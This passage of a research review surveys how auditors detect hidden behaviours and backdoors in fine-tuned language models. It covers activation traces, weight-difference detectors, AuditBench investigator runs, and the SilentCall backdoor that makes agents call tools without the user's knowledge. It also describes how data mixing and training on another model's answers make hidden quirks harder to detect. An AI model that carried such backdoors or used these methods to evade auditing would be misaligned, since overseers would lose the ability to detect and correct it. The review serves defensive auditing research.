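The standard for identifying the broad purpose was lenient. For a model trained on dangerous medical advice, the agent only had to recognize that the subject was medicine. When the agent could not ask any questions, it reliably noticed that something was wrong in only three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

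Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes on all inputs. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, as expected if the shift helped on that data. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of three models, which suggests the shift was harmful outside the fine-tuning data.

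This kind of trace shows what the training examples had in common, which may not include the behavior an inspector cares about. Suppose a trigger appears in one text in 10,000 and shifts the activations by 50 units along some direction. Averaged over all the texts, the shift is 0.005 units, which would be too small to distinguish from the other differences. The method could still reveal a backdoor if the backdoor's training data left a more general trace, but it would not be measuring the response to the trigger.

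### When the data is broader

If the traces come from narrow data, they should weaken as the data becomes more varied. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in different amounts of ordinary text. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never exceeded the level for identifying the broad purpose. The models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the weakening may reflect weaker learning.

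For models fine-tuned on harmful advice, mixing in ordinary conversations made the traces fainter but reduced misalignment only slightly, so a fainter trace does not necessarily mean a safer model. The traces had not vanished, because the agent still did better than one that could only ask questions.

Traces also appeared outside the directions that the method had found. Minder and colleagues retrained three models while removing the five average differences from the middle layer's activations throughout training. Substantial traces remained in all three, and the agent's task became harder in only one. The retrained models evidently encoded the same subject in other ways.

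Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Three image-and-text models fine-tuned for food, biomedical or satellite images had clearer traces than the chat models but weaker ones than the 33 model organisms. These models are closer to the ones that companies release, and the results suggest that an inspector would learn much less from them than from the model organisms.

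Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data is a less reliable way to hide a behavior. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, mixing made the oracles substantially less accurate in two, more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they adjusted the training so that the mixed and unmixed models showed the behavior about equally often. This may explain why the results disagree, although the two studies also used different behaviors and different tests.

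Training a model on another model's answers hid the behavior much more reliably. Szablewski and colleagues took models with a trained-in quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and trained clean models from a different family on their answers. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. One possible reason is that artificial training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on the activations. A student learns only from its teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in otherwise ordinary writing.

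### Why test models may overstate detectability

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models in which bad behavior emerges more diffusely. They explicitly trained each model to show a single chosen behavior, using data made for that purpose. Because all the adapters are LoRAs, it is unclear how much of their detectability comes from low rank and how much from narrow data.

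Activation traces seem to depend more on narrow training data than on LoRA's limit on rank. Minder and colleagues retrained three small models on three sets of false facts with full fine-tuning, which has no such limit, and the traces were slightly stronger than with LoRA. This is strong evidence that low rank is not the reason the traces are detectable.

Methods that read the weights may depend more on LoRA. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* describes an adapter, trained only on rank-1 LoRAs, that enables a model to answer questions about its own weight updates. It worked well on updates with unseen triggers and, in a separate test, on higher-rank LoRAs, but less well on full fine-tuning. *LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, using language models that take a LoRA's weights as input. Since every AuditBench model is a LoRA, this result does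 not show how well such a method would work on full fine-tuning.

### What a defender can still do

Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some kinds of models can contain undetectable backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan say that WeightWatch is not robust to an adversary who knows the method. A clean result from any single test therefore can't establish that a model is safe, but a defender can combine tests that tend to miss different things.

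Weights and activations do not always give equally clear evidence of a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) studies agents with a backdoor that makes them call software tools without the user's knowledge. The poisoned models scored about the same on standard evaluations as benign models trained the same way but without the poisoned half of the data. At both sizes tested, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base model than the benign model's had. Activations on 500 prompts without the trigger separated the two clearly at 8 billion parameters but only barely at 4 billion. The weight measure compares the overall distribution of weights before and after training, so it does not require the backdoor to lie in a few directions.

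An investigator can also use evidence from inside a model to decide what to ask. In AuditBench, one hidden behavior is skepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when the user brings up specific legislation. Among models that were trained on documents and given the weaker method for preventing confession, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder that highlighted features for AI governance, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

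More tools do not always help. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 tools made the investigator less successful than it was with chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some tools produced false leads that the investigator spent its time on. Different tests can also miss the same models. If two tests each miss 40% of bad models, using both misses only 16% if their failures are independent, but still 40% if they fail on the same models. Conversation-trained models were hard for both rank-1 truncation and most of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools, so the failures are probably not independent.

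A defender who suspects a particular behavior can test for it by trying to teach it to the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* is based on the expectation that a model will learn a behavior fastest if it already has it. The experiment fine-tuned 5% of each model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of a behavior. In four of five model organisms, this brought out the hidden behavior about as often as full fine-tuning did, but only when the examples matched that behavior. The fifth model's hidden behavior was leaving out some of the items in a task, which was hard to teach to any of the models, even the one that already did it. The test works without a special direction in the weights or activations, but the defender needs a good guess about which behavior to look for.

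Developers control the training, so they can also save a copy of the model before each stage and compare it with the copy from afterwards. Each weight difference then contains fewer unrelated changes. In the earlier example, a behavior of strength 1 ranked hundredth in the whole update. If the other changes made in the stage that added it were only a twentieth as strong as those in the whole update, the strongest of them would have a strength of 0.5 and the behavior would rank first. Minder and colleagues likewise found clearer traces when they compared a fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from than when they compared it with the earlier base model, although their agent identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about equally well in both cases.

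Developers can also train a matched control, as in *SilentCall*, by leaving out a suspicious part of the data and keeping everything else the same. They can search the data for triggers and harmful examples, which someone who receives only the finished weights cannot do.
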